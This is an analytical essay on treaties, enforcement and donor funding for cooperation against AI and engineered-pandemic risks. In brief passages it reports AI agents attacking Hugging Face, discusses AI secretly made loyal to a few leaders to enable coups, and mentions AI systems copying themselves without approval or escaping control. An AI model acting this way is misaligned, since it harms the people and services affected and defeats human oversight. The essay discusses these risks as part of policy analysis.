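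The hardest problem for such studies is selection, because states often sign treaties that commit them only to what they already meant to do. Suppose 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and 50 are interested. All of the uninterested countries join a treaty banning the weapons, but only ten of the interested ones do. If the treaty has no effect, and 1% of the uninterested countries and 30% of the interested ones try to build a bomb, the results are as follows.

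| | Countries | Countries that try to build a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 110 | 4 (3.6%) |
| Outsiders | 40 | 12 (30%) |

The treaty appears to cut the danger by a factor of eight, even though it has had no effect. Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed it for diplomatic rewards, expecting few consequences for breaking it.

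### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best test of arms control is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It lets five members keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the others, which must accept international inspections of their nuclear sites. In return, the others get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

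In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) collected 13 earlier statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of them linked membership with less pursuit of nuclear weapons, and seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship. In their own analysis, Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for some states being more inclined to join than others, and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

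CSIS, an American think tank, questions whether statistics can settle the matter. Nearly every country has joined, so researchers have few outsiders to compare with members, and the treaty may have influenced the outsiders too. Other evidence is more encouraging. No country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while it was subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

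The treaty did not achieve this alone. It gave governments a common standard and inspections to back it, but much of the reward for compliance came from alliances outside it. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to want their own weapons. In the 1970s it also pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on its protection, to stop work that could have led to a bomb.

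### Letting members leave

An NPT member can withdraw with three months' notice if it says that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Only North Korea has done so. It built up its nuclear industry as a member, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Finke notes that the UN doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but years of sanctions have not reversed it.

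States also leave treaties when their region becomes more dangerous. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew from the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. Governments might likewise leave an AI agreement if they thought a rival was about to gain a decisive lead.

Forbidding withdrawal wouldn't necessarily help. Under the general law of treaties, a state usually can't leave a treaty that says nothing about withdrawal, but a government that feels trapped can break the treaty, and one that fears being trapped can refuse to join. Finke therefore counts a plausible way out among the things that make an agreement acceptable. He recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement. About seven in ten of the 86 agreements in a study he cites require more.

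The notice period is useful only if other members can respond before a departing member gains the forbidden capability. A country that leaves with thousands of advanced chips could start a large training run the next day. To prevent this, the 2025 draft treaty would require a departing member to give up its large clusters, much as a nuclear agreement might require it to return imported reactors. A similar rule wouldn't work for biology, because a country can't give up what its scientists have learned.

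### Penalties for AI and biology

The penalty needed to deter a violation depends on how much the violator would gain by succeeding and how likely others are to stop it in time. Suppose success would be worth 100 to a government. If others have an 80% chance of stopping it, a penalty above 25 is enough, because 0.8 × 25 equals 0.2 × 100. If they have only a 20% chance, the penalty must exceed 400.

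Contagious weapons offer most governments a much smaller prize, since they are slow, hard to aim and likely to infect the attacker's own people. If success is worth 5, penalties above 1.25 and 20 are enough to deter a violation in the same two cases. An AI system far ahead of its rivals might be worth much more than 100 and might also protect its owner from punishment. Threats of later sanctions would then deter nobody, so an AI agreement depends far more on catching a violation early.

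Trade restrictions suit AI better. A country that can't buy advanced chips will struggle to build a forbidden system, so cutting off supply limits the danger as well as punishing the violator, as the Montreal Protocol's ban on trading ozone-depleting chemicals did. Withholding the machines that make the chips would be even more effective.

In biology, restricting a country's access to laboratory equipment, DNA or medicines could backfire. The country would be less able to detect and contain an outbreak, which could then spread to the countries that imposed the restrictions. Governments could instead refuse imports from DNA suppliers that don't screen orders. This would put pressure on those suppliers without depriving hospitals of supplies.

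Some duties may not require states to join a new treaty. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, already obliges every state to have laws that keep terrorists from getting biological weapons. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that this resolution and the Biological Weapons Convention provide a legal basis for screening DNA orders, and that governments need only clarify that both require it. It acknowledges that consensus on even this will be difficult.

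Manfred Kohler, founder of the Regulatory Institute, proposed much stronger measures in The Regulatory Review. Experts or governments would identify urgent existential risks by a qualified majority, and every member would have to act against them or ask for help. Kohler also proposed adding an "existential risk sanction clause" to agreements on other subjects. If a state failed to act, its partners could suspend their obligations to it under those agreements. If some signatories refused the clause, the others would cancel the agreement and sign a new one without them.

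This would give states a much stronger reason not to defect, and one large economy could start by demanding the clause in its own agreements. But it would risk useful cooperation on trade or aviation over a danger that governments assess very differently. A majority that considered AI development reckless could use the clause against the United States, which would probably never accept it. The plan is more plausible for a narrow duty that nearly everyone accepts, such as allowing investigators into the site of a suspected laboratory leak.

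### One state's veto

Governments first have to agree on a text, and the procedure they use can affect how strong the text is. Under a consensus rule, any state can block a proposal. If each of 128 states had an independent 1% chance of objecting, the chance that none would object would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 members and makes decisions by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

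Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the original proposal was to "negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still included a commitment to negotiate an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", though no longer necessarily a binding one. Russia objected to both parts. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

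The conference agreed to develop a possible accord by 2028, which Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called a "significant achievement", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Supporters of a treaty considered it a failure. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for binding rules, thought the United States had weakened the text alongside Russia. But diplomats at the talks said that Russia had acted in bad faith while the Americans had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

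Poirier and Hoffman found signs that treaties have smaller effects when more countries negotiate them, perhaps because each country whose agreement is needed weakens the text. But a smaller group still has to include the states whose conduct most needs to change. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions left arms talks in Geneva and concluded their own treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China did not join and kept their cluster munitions, though such a treaty can still change opinion and shrink the market for a weapon. A treaty on unaligned AI without the United States and China would leave out the developers most likely to cause a disaster.

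A coalition of willing countries would achieve more with measures that don't depend on any single country, such as common laboratory rules or DNA screening, because each country that joins reduces the risk. The Biological Weapons Convention's Working Group needs consensus, but if its December session fails, willing members could adopt such rules among themselves.

### How strong enforcement could go wrong

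All of this assumes that stronger enforcement is better. The best-known argument for very strong enforcement is in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly every ball so far has been helpful or mixed, but a later one could be a technology that makes it easy to destroy civilisation. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials.

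In such a world, nearly perfect policing might not be enough. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass destruction, about 8,000 people would. A system that stopped 99.9% of them would miss about eight. Bostrom concluded that a civilisation with such a technology would probably need both very effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while computers and officials watched for dangerous activity. He did not recommend building this now, and acknowledged that it could be badly abused.

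The economist Bryan Caplan warned about that abuse in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past totalitarian governments lost control partly because leaders died and their successors loosened restrictions, and partly because people could compare their lives with those in freer countries. A totalitarian world government would leave no freer countries to compare with or escape to, and better surveillance could help it suppress opponents. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance of such a government appearing in the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. That would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, even if nobody died.

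Caplan's 5% estimate for lasting tyranny, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5% a century, one twentieth of Ord's estimate for unaligned AI. Both figures are guesses, and a global enforcement system could raise the risk of tyranny while lowering the risk from AI. Suppose a modest agreement cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 8% and creates no risk of tyranny, while a much stricter one cuts it to 5% but adds a 4% chance of lasting tyranny. The total risk is then 8% under the modest agreement and almost 9% under the strict one.

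A single international AI project could concentrate power even without a world government. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace many of them, and that its developers could secretly make it loyal to a few leaders. If only one project had such AI, perhaps nobody outside it could resist.

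Supporters of a joint project can answer that a race may also end with one winner, possibly a single company or government that answers to nobody else. Several governments could run the joint project together, inspect its models for hidden loyalties and require one another's consent for major decisions. These safeguards are better than none, but they would have to survive a change of government in every member country, and the officials running such a powerful project would have strong reasons to weaken them.

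### Narrower checks

Most measures proposed for AI and biology are far narrower than the surveillance Bostrom described. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre doesn't need to know what ordinary people say or write. DNA screening involves a few hundred suppliers and their customers, and a supplier can keep its records private unless an order raises suspicion. Such checks are possible because the dangerous work still passes through a few places.

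Treaties can also work without a world government. The NPT's inspectors have no army, and governments remain responsible for responding to what the inspectors find. Finke mentions proposals in which members would each hold a key to the others' AI infrastructure and could stop development by withholding it. This would allow quick punishment without a global police force. However, a government could also withhold its key to win an unrelated dispute, so the lock would have to affect only large training runs, not hospitals or banks.

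The right to leave an international institution lets a state that cheats avoid the rules by withdrawing, but it also protects other members by letting them leave if a dictator takes over the institution.

Checks that are narrow today may have to widen. Better training methods could eventually require inspectors to monitor personal computers, and benchtop synthesizers could require them to monitor thousands of laboratories. Governments would then face Bostrom's choice, unless they had already developed defences such as better vaccines and more secure software. They could keep monitoring records under the control of national courts and require monitoring powers to expire unless members renew them. An expiry date would make abuse harder to sustain, but it could also end the checks just as the technology became easier to misuse.

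## What donors can buy

Governments would pay for most of the inspectors and monitoring that an agreement needs. A private donor can pay for earlier work that makes an agreement more likely, such as research, unofficial talks and public campaigns. Ohl argued in a 2021 forum post that donors should fund more of this work, and supported his argument with rough numbers.

### The estimate in the forum post

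Ohl began with Ord's estimates of the risk this century, 10% for unaligned AI and 3.3% for engineered pandemics. He guessed that better international cooperation alone could prevent at least 1 in 20 of these catastrophes. A twentieth of the combined 13.3% is 0.67 percentage points, within his range of 0.5 to 1 point.

The 1 in 20 estimate comes mainly from intuition. Ohl supported it with an analogy to the Cold War. He thought earlier arms control could have prevented roughly a tenth of the incidents that almost led to nuclear war. He was about 60% confident that cooperation could remove a significant share of the risks from unaligned AI and engineered pandemics.

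He then scored the cause with a method from 80,000 Hours, in which two extra points mean about ten times as much.

| | Score | Ohl's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 14 (high) | Cooperation could cut existential risk by 0.5 to 1 point |
| Neglectedness | 6 (medium) | About $114 million a year already goes to related work |
| Tractability | 4 (medium) | Cooperation has a moderate record when its benefits are uncertain |

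The importance score measures the value of cooperation once governments have achieved it. A donor can only change the chance that they will achieve it, and the estimate leaves out the size of that change. The tractability score comes closest to measuring it, because in this method a 4 means that doubling the effort would solve about 1% of the problem. But Ohl based his score on the general history of cooperation and did not work out how a particular grant would lead to a treaty.

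### From a donation to lives saved

Suppose $100 million raised the chance of successful cooperation by 1 percentage point. Since success would reduce the risk by 0.67 percentage points, the donation would reduce it by an average of 0.0067 points. If a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive today, that would avert about 545,000 deaths on average, at a cost of about $180 each. This estimate excludes people not yet born.

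The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best charities save a life for a few thousand dollars. To match them at $5,000 per death averted, the $100 million would have to raise the chance of cooperation by only about 1 in 2,700. This figure is the product of several guesses, so a tenfold error in any of them would change it tenfold.

| Assumptions | Cost per expected death averted |
|---|---|
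| As above | $180 |
| The two risks are a tenth as large | $1,800 |
| Cooperation also prevents only 1 in 200 catastrophes | $18,000 |
| The donation also raises the chance of cooperation by only 0.1 points | $180,000 |

A donation can also do harm. Suppose a campaign is equally likely to raise the chance of an agreement by 2 percentage points or to lower it by 1 point by making the subject partisan. The average gain is then half a point, and the cost per death prevented doubles to about $370. If the possible loss were also 2 points, the average gain would be zero.

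In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie more cautiously assumed that spending $250 billion on biosecurity over a century would reduce biological existential risk by 1% of its size. Using Ord's 3.3% risk estimate and counting only people alive now, that is about $91,000 per expected death averted. They still found that preventing extinction could be a better use of money than preventing smaller outbreaks, because extinction would also mean that no future generations would exist.

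Their cost estimate is about 500 times the $180 in the illustration, partly because they included the price of the protection itself. The $100 million covers only persuading governments, not what governments would then spend on inspections or any benefits they would lose by delaying AI. A fair comparison between causes has to include both.

### The case for public money

Governments could justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes with the methods they already use for road safety. Shulman and Thornley argue this for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They combined Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. This gave about a 17% chance that one of the three kills at least 5 billion people within a century, or 1.85% within a decade.

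Shulman and Thornley proposed a package that includes vaccine research, protective equipment, pathogen detection and AI safety research. They expected it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so if Americans faced the same danger as everyone else, the package would save at least 181,500 American lives on average.

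American agencies value safety measures by what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. At the lowest official figure, $7 million for each life saved, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assumed that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit is worth

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

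The package is therefore worth its cost even if the US government cares only about Americans. Shulman and Thornley thought a reduction of 0.5 points was more realistic. That would make the benefits more than five times the cost, or more than 20 times with assumptions about the value of a life and the discount rate that are also less cautious.

The reduction in risk is again a matter of judgement. Shulman and Thornley claimed that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the possible worlds that fit the present evidence. Their case for the pandemic measures is better supported, because it doesn't depend on forecasts of something that has never happened. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would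 cost.

This is a stronger argument for vaccines and detectors than for diplomacy. The package includes the $80 million a year that Ord recommended for the Biological Weapons Convention, but over ten years that is only $0.8 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley list. Their one direct argument for cooperation is that a measure costing $1 trillion and cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

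Donors could try to influence this public spending. Suppose a $10 million project made governments 1 percentage point more likely to spend $10 billion on measures worth five times their cost. The expected benefit, net of the government spending, would be 1% of $40 billion, or $400 million. As before, the result depends on the 1-point increase, which nobody knows how to measure.

### How much money there is

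Ohl added up the budgets of eight organisations and got about $57 million a year. Most of that came from the budgets of the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, for which he used upper estimates. He thought the total was probably too high because all eight did other work. He then doubled it to $114 million to allow for research on trade, climate and other subjects that might help. He also warned that money is a poor measure of neglect here, since the attention of senior officials matters more.

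One of the eight organizations on the list, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024. Another, the Future of Life Institute, had an income of $2.4 million in 2019 but received cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million in 2021. Governments have also entered the field. The UK AI Security Institute alone has had a budget of about £66 million a year, more than Ohl's original total, though most of that pays for testing and research.

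Biology receives far more money, but little of it goes to cooperation on the worst risks. The figures in the first three rows of the next table come from 80,000 Hours.

| Purpose | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Preventing and limiting disease outbreaks worldwide (2024 estimate) | $130 billion |
| US biodefence (2026) | $27 billion, up from $17 billion in 2019 |
| Reducing the most catastrophic biological risks (older estimate) | About $1 billion |
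| Organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban (2024) | About €82 million |
| Biological Weapons Convention (2024) | Just over $2.1 million |

The last figure comes from *อนุสัญญาห้ามอาวุธชีวภาพ Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the treaty. It works out to about $11,000 for each member state. Ord pointed out in 2020 that the treaty's budget was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

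The value of a new grant depends heavily on how much existing spending counts as relevant. Suppose each doubling of total spending does the same amount of good. If the world already spends $114 million a year, another $100 million is nine tenths of a doubling. If it already spends $1 billion, the same grant is about a seventh of a doubling and does roughly a seventh as much good.

### The treaty's small office

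The Biological Weapons Convention has no organisation of its own to carry it out. Members created an Implementation Support Unit in 2006 to organise meetings, collect yearly reports and help countries join. In 2022 they increased its staff from three to four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five officers and an intern who served at the meeting.

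More money would help with some of this work. The European Union has paid for a regional workshop and a fellowship for young scientists. The Global Partnership, a group of governments, is paying for a four-year project in Africa, where several members had asked for help, according to UNODA. Nine countries have joined the treaty since 2017, and a record 113 members have sent in a yearly report. But countries also join for their own reasons, and the reports are still not checked.

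In December 2024 the United States suggested a much larger body for the treaty, which would cost about €41 million a year, roughly half as much as the chemical weapons organisation. Its staff would make mandatory visits to biodefence sites and the highest-security laboratories. CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024) reports that Sweden preferred a small body to a large one.

A private donor could not simply pay for such a body, because members have to agree on what it may do. Members have struggled even to discuss the current budget. According to CBW Events (2025), the yearly meetings since 2022 have done little more than arrange the next year's meetings, because Russia objected to the rules on observers.

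Late payments by members, a simpler problem, led to a reserve fund in 2018, which has eased the shortages without ending them. The chair of the 2024 talks warned that new bodies without enough money and staff would be set up to fail. A lack of money can therefore become the obstacle after an agreement. Until then, a budget of $80 million would not buy permission to inspect laboratories and would mostly pay for more workshops and reports.

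### What money has bought

The results of this kind of work are easy to exaggerate. Participants may claim that a paper or meeting influenced a government, but showing this requires independent evidence that the government would otherwise have acted differently.

| Work | Output | Influence claimed | Influence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash meetings of Soviet and Western scientists | Talks on missile defence from 1964 | Prepared Soviet leaders for the 1972 treaty | Partly, through historical research |
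| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Four meetings by July 2025 and joint statements | Gave governments a common scientific position | Not established |
| Research on hotlines | Proposals for direct links between leaders | Supplied the idea for the 1963 hotline | The idea came first, but a crisis prompted its adoption |
| Private verification research | Seismic stations near a Soviet nuclear test site in 1986 | Made inspections easier to accept | Clear for the stations, uncertain for later treaties |
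| Standards bodies | Screening software and draft rules | Raised the standard of DNA screening | Possible to measure by how many suppliers use them |
| Public campaigns | Letters, advertising and protests | Created pressure for treaties | Good for landmines, weak for AI |

### Unofficial talks

Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from different countries, often held with their governments' knowledge. The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 with money from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against defences that shoot down nuclear missiles. They reasoned that the other side would build more missiles to overwhelm such a defence.

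Their Soviet colleagues and Soviet leaders were sceptical. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still told President Lyndon Johnson that defences saved lives and that offensive weapons were the real problem. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used interviews and Soviet documents to argue that the scientists' contacts had helped to change Soviet policy.

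The Soviet government had other reasons to sign, since its defences around Moscow worked poorly and it feared that the United States would build better ones. Evangelista's evidence makes some influence likely, but it can't show that there would have been no treaty without Pugwash. Pugwash is also famous because a treaty followed. Many other dialogues produced nothing that anyone remembers, so its record is a poor guide to what the average dialogue achieves.

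The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, since October 2023. At the 2024 meeting in Beijing, the scientists called for red lines, including one against AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. Governments have since taken up some of the same concerns, but other scientists, AI companies and the incidents of 2026 also pushed them to do so.

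A dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University comes closer to an official result. In 2024, Biden and Xi promised to keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons, an idea the dialogue's participants had discussed for several years. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so any influence would have been on China, where outsiders can see little of how leaders make decisions. The dialogue may have mattered a great deal, but a donor can't tell from the timing.

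### Ready-made ideas and working devices

The physicist Leo Szilard suggested a Moscow–Washington hotline to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1960, and the economist Thomas Schelling also promoted the idea. The two governments set it up in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The earlier proposals probably made it easier to act quickly, but leaders wanted a hotline because of the crisis. Now that the US and China have agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, Karson and Koh's plan for one could help in the same way.

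Research on verification can have a more visible effect. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Many American officials had doubted that the Soviet Union would ever allow foreign monitoring there, but under Mikhail Gorbachev it did. The stations also collected data on how well such equipment could detect a test. Gorbachev was already looking for ways to slow the arms race, so the project's effect on later treaties is less certain.

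A similar project for AI could test power sensors, or the inexpensive network taps that Cankaya and colleagues proposed, in a working data centre. The donor would learn whether the device worked even if no government ever signed an agreement, and few other ways of supporting cooperation give such a clear answer for so little money. If it worked, a government that had thought verification impossible would have one less reason to refuse an agreement.

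Donors can also measure some of the results of standards bodies' work. A funder of IBBIS can ask how many suppliers have adopted its DNA screening software and whether they catch more of the dangerous test orders. It is harder to tell why suppliers improve their screening. The German supplier that did so was responding to American funding rules, not to a voluntary standard.

### Campaigns and reports

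Public campaigns reach many more people but have less predictable effects. Ohl imagined spending $1 billion to fill every advertising slot in the Super Bowl, the American football final, with warnings about an AI race, which would reach nearly 100 million viewers. Fifty minutes of airtime at $5 million per half minute would cost $500 million, leaving $500 million for production. He thought this could make a treaty more likely, but did not estimate by how much.

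The International Campaign to Ban Landmines shows that public pressure can work. It began in 1992, and by 1997 campaigners and sympathetic governments had secured a treaty that most countries later joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023 gathered more than 30,000 signatures for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but no leading developer paused.

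Written advice costs even less. *Existential Risk* (2017), a Global Priorities Project report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, drew on three workshops and narrowed more than 100 proposals to three. One was to build international support for reducing existential risk, with options including declarations and representation for future generations. UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in 2024, but it is hard to tell whether the report contributed, because many organisations had asked for something similar.

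NTI argues more broadly that non-governmental organisations can help the talks on biological weapons by explaining new science to diplomats, developing practical tools and supporting delegations that have few staff. This could plausibly help a small country take part. It is less relevant to the hardest disputes, in which Russia, the United States and India have enough experts but want different things.

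### Would governments act anyway?

The events of 2026 support the view that donors aren't needed. After Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, governments did more about AI incidents in a few months than they had in several years when they had only reports to read. If a visible danger is enough to make governments cooperate, donors who fund advocacy are paying for cooperation that would have happened anyway. Ohl considered this the most plausible objection to his argument and thought it applied especially to engineered pandemics.

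But even when an incident makes officials want to act, they have to decide what to do. When Trump and Xi agreed on a channel, for instance, nobody had defined what counted as an incident. Officials in a hurry tend to use whatever proposals are available, so research done beforehand can still affect the result. It can also bring cooperation forward. If the 0.67 points of risk were spread evenly over a century, starting a year earlier would reduce risk by 0.0067 points, the same as the extra percentage point in the earlier illustration. If most of the danger lies in the next few years, as Amodei fears, starting a year earlier would reduce risk by far more.

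Some disasters also give no useful warning. A government may take a small AI break-in seriously and still have time to respond, but the first engineered pandemic could be the catastrophe. In that respect, the case for early work is stronger for biology than for AI, even though governments have more reason to cooperate on biology.

### Would technical work do more good?

Ohl argued that cooperation should have at least the same priority as safety research, which could be wasted if a race led a careless developer to ignore it. But a technical remedy can work where diplomacy fails. For pandemics, 80,000 Hours recommends reusable respirators that filter out about 99% of particles, cost less than $50 and last more than ten years in storage. A donor with $100 million could buy at least two million of them without needing any foreign government to agree. They would protect essential workers against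 almost any airborne pathogen, including one designed to defeat vaccines.

Respirators for the world's essential workers would cost around $50 billion over 20 years, which is more than private donors are likely to pay. Persuading governments to share the cost is a form of cooperation, but a country that bought its own respirators would be safer whatever the others did. This gives donors a good reason to prefer protective equipment and pathogen detection to another attempt at a biological inspection treaty.

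Respirators can protect a country's people in a pandemic even if other countries don't cooperate. AI has no equivalent safeguard, because a country that aligns its own systems is still exposed to a foreign system that escapes control. Cooperation is therefore harder to replace for AI, though it is also harder to achieve. Research on how to verify compliance is a useful compromise between technical work and diplomacy, because it has a testable result and would make an agreement more practical.

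### Can a donor tell whether it worked?

Ohl acknowledged that nobody can run a randomised trial of a UN resolution. Failure is also hard to interpret. Suppose a donor supports ten projects, each with a 10% chance of changing a government's policy. The chance that none succeeds is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so an excellent set of grants would look worthless about a third of the time. The donor might then stop funding good work, or keep funding bad work by insisting that success was always unlikely.

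Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should not take such estimates at face value. The rougher an estimate, the more a donor should adjust it towards what similar projects usually achieve. By this reasoning, the estimate of $180 per death averted is so uncertain that it should hardly change the mind of someone who expected an ordinary result. This uncertainty does not show that the true value is low, since an uncertain estimate is weak evidence in either direction.

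Donors can learn more from a grant if they decide beforehand what would count as progress. Someone proposing a hotline, for example, could name the agency that should adopt it and set a deadline. An independent evaluator could later ask officials where their ideas came from and compare drafts from before and after a meeting. These methods would separate work that officials used from work they never read, but would not show how many deaths a grant had prevented.

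### When money runs out of uses

Ohl expected cooperation to run out of good uses for money sooner than technical research would. People are probably scarcer than money, because a useful dialogue needs Chinese scientists whose officials listen to them, and the number of such scientists is limited. If five foundations each start a dialogue, they may invite the same 20 people, who will then have less time for their research and for advising their own governments.

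Laws also limit what donors can fund. Since 2017, China has required foreign non-profits to register with the police or obtain approval for temporary activities, which makes it difficult to fund independent groups there. In the United States, private foundations generally can't earmark grants for lobbying, although they can pay for research and public education. Ohl considered political advocacy the best way to promote cooperation, so the lobbying restriction rules out some of what he most wanted foundations to fund.

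Large donors can also make cooperation look less independent. A Chinese official may distrust a proposal paid for by an American technology billionaire, so Cremer and Kemp's concern about a field that relies on a few funders applies here. Taking contributions from several countries and publishing who paid for what would both help.

These limits make a sudden $100 million for cooperation hard to spend well. Grants of a few million dollars could pay for a verification test, a small team to work on defining incidents, or technical advisers for poorer countries' delegations in Geneva. A donor could then give more to the projects that officials use.
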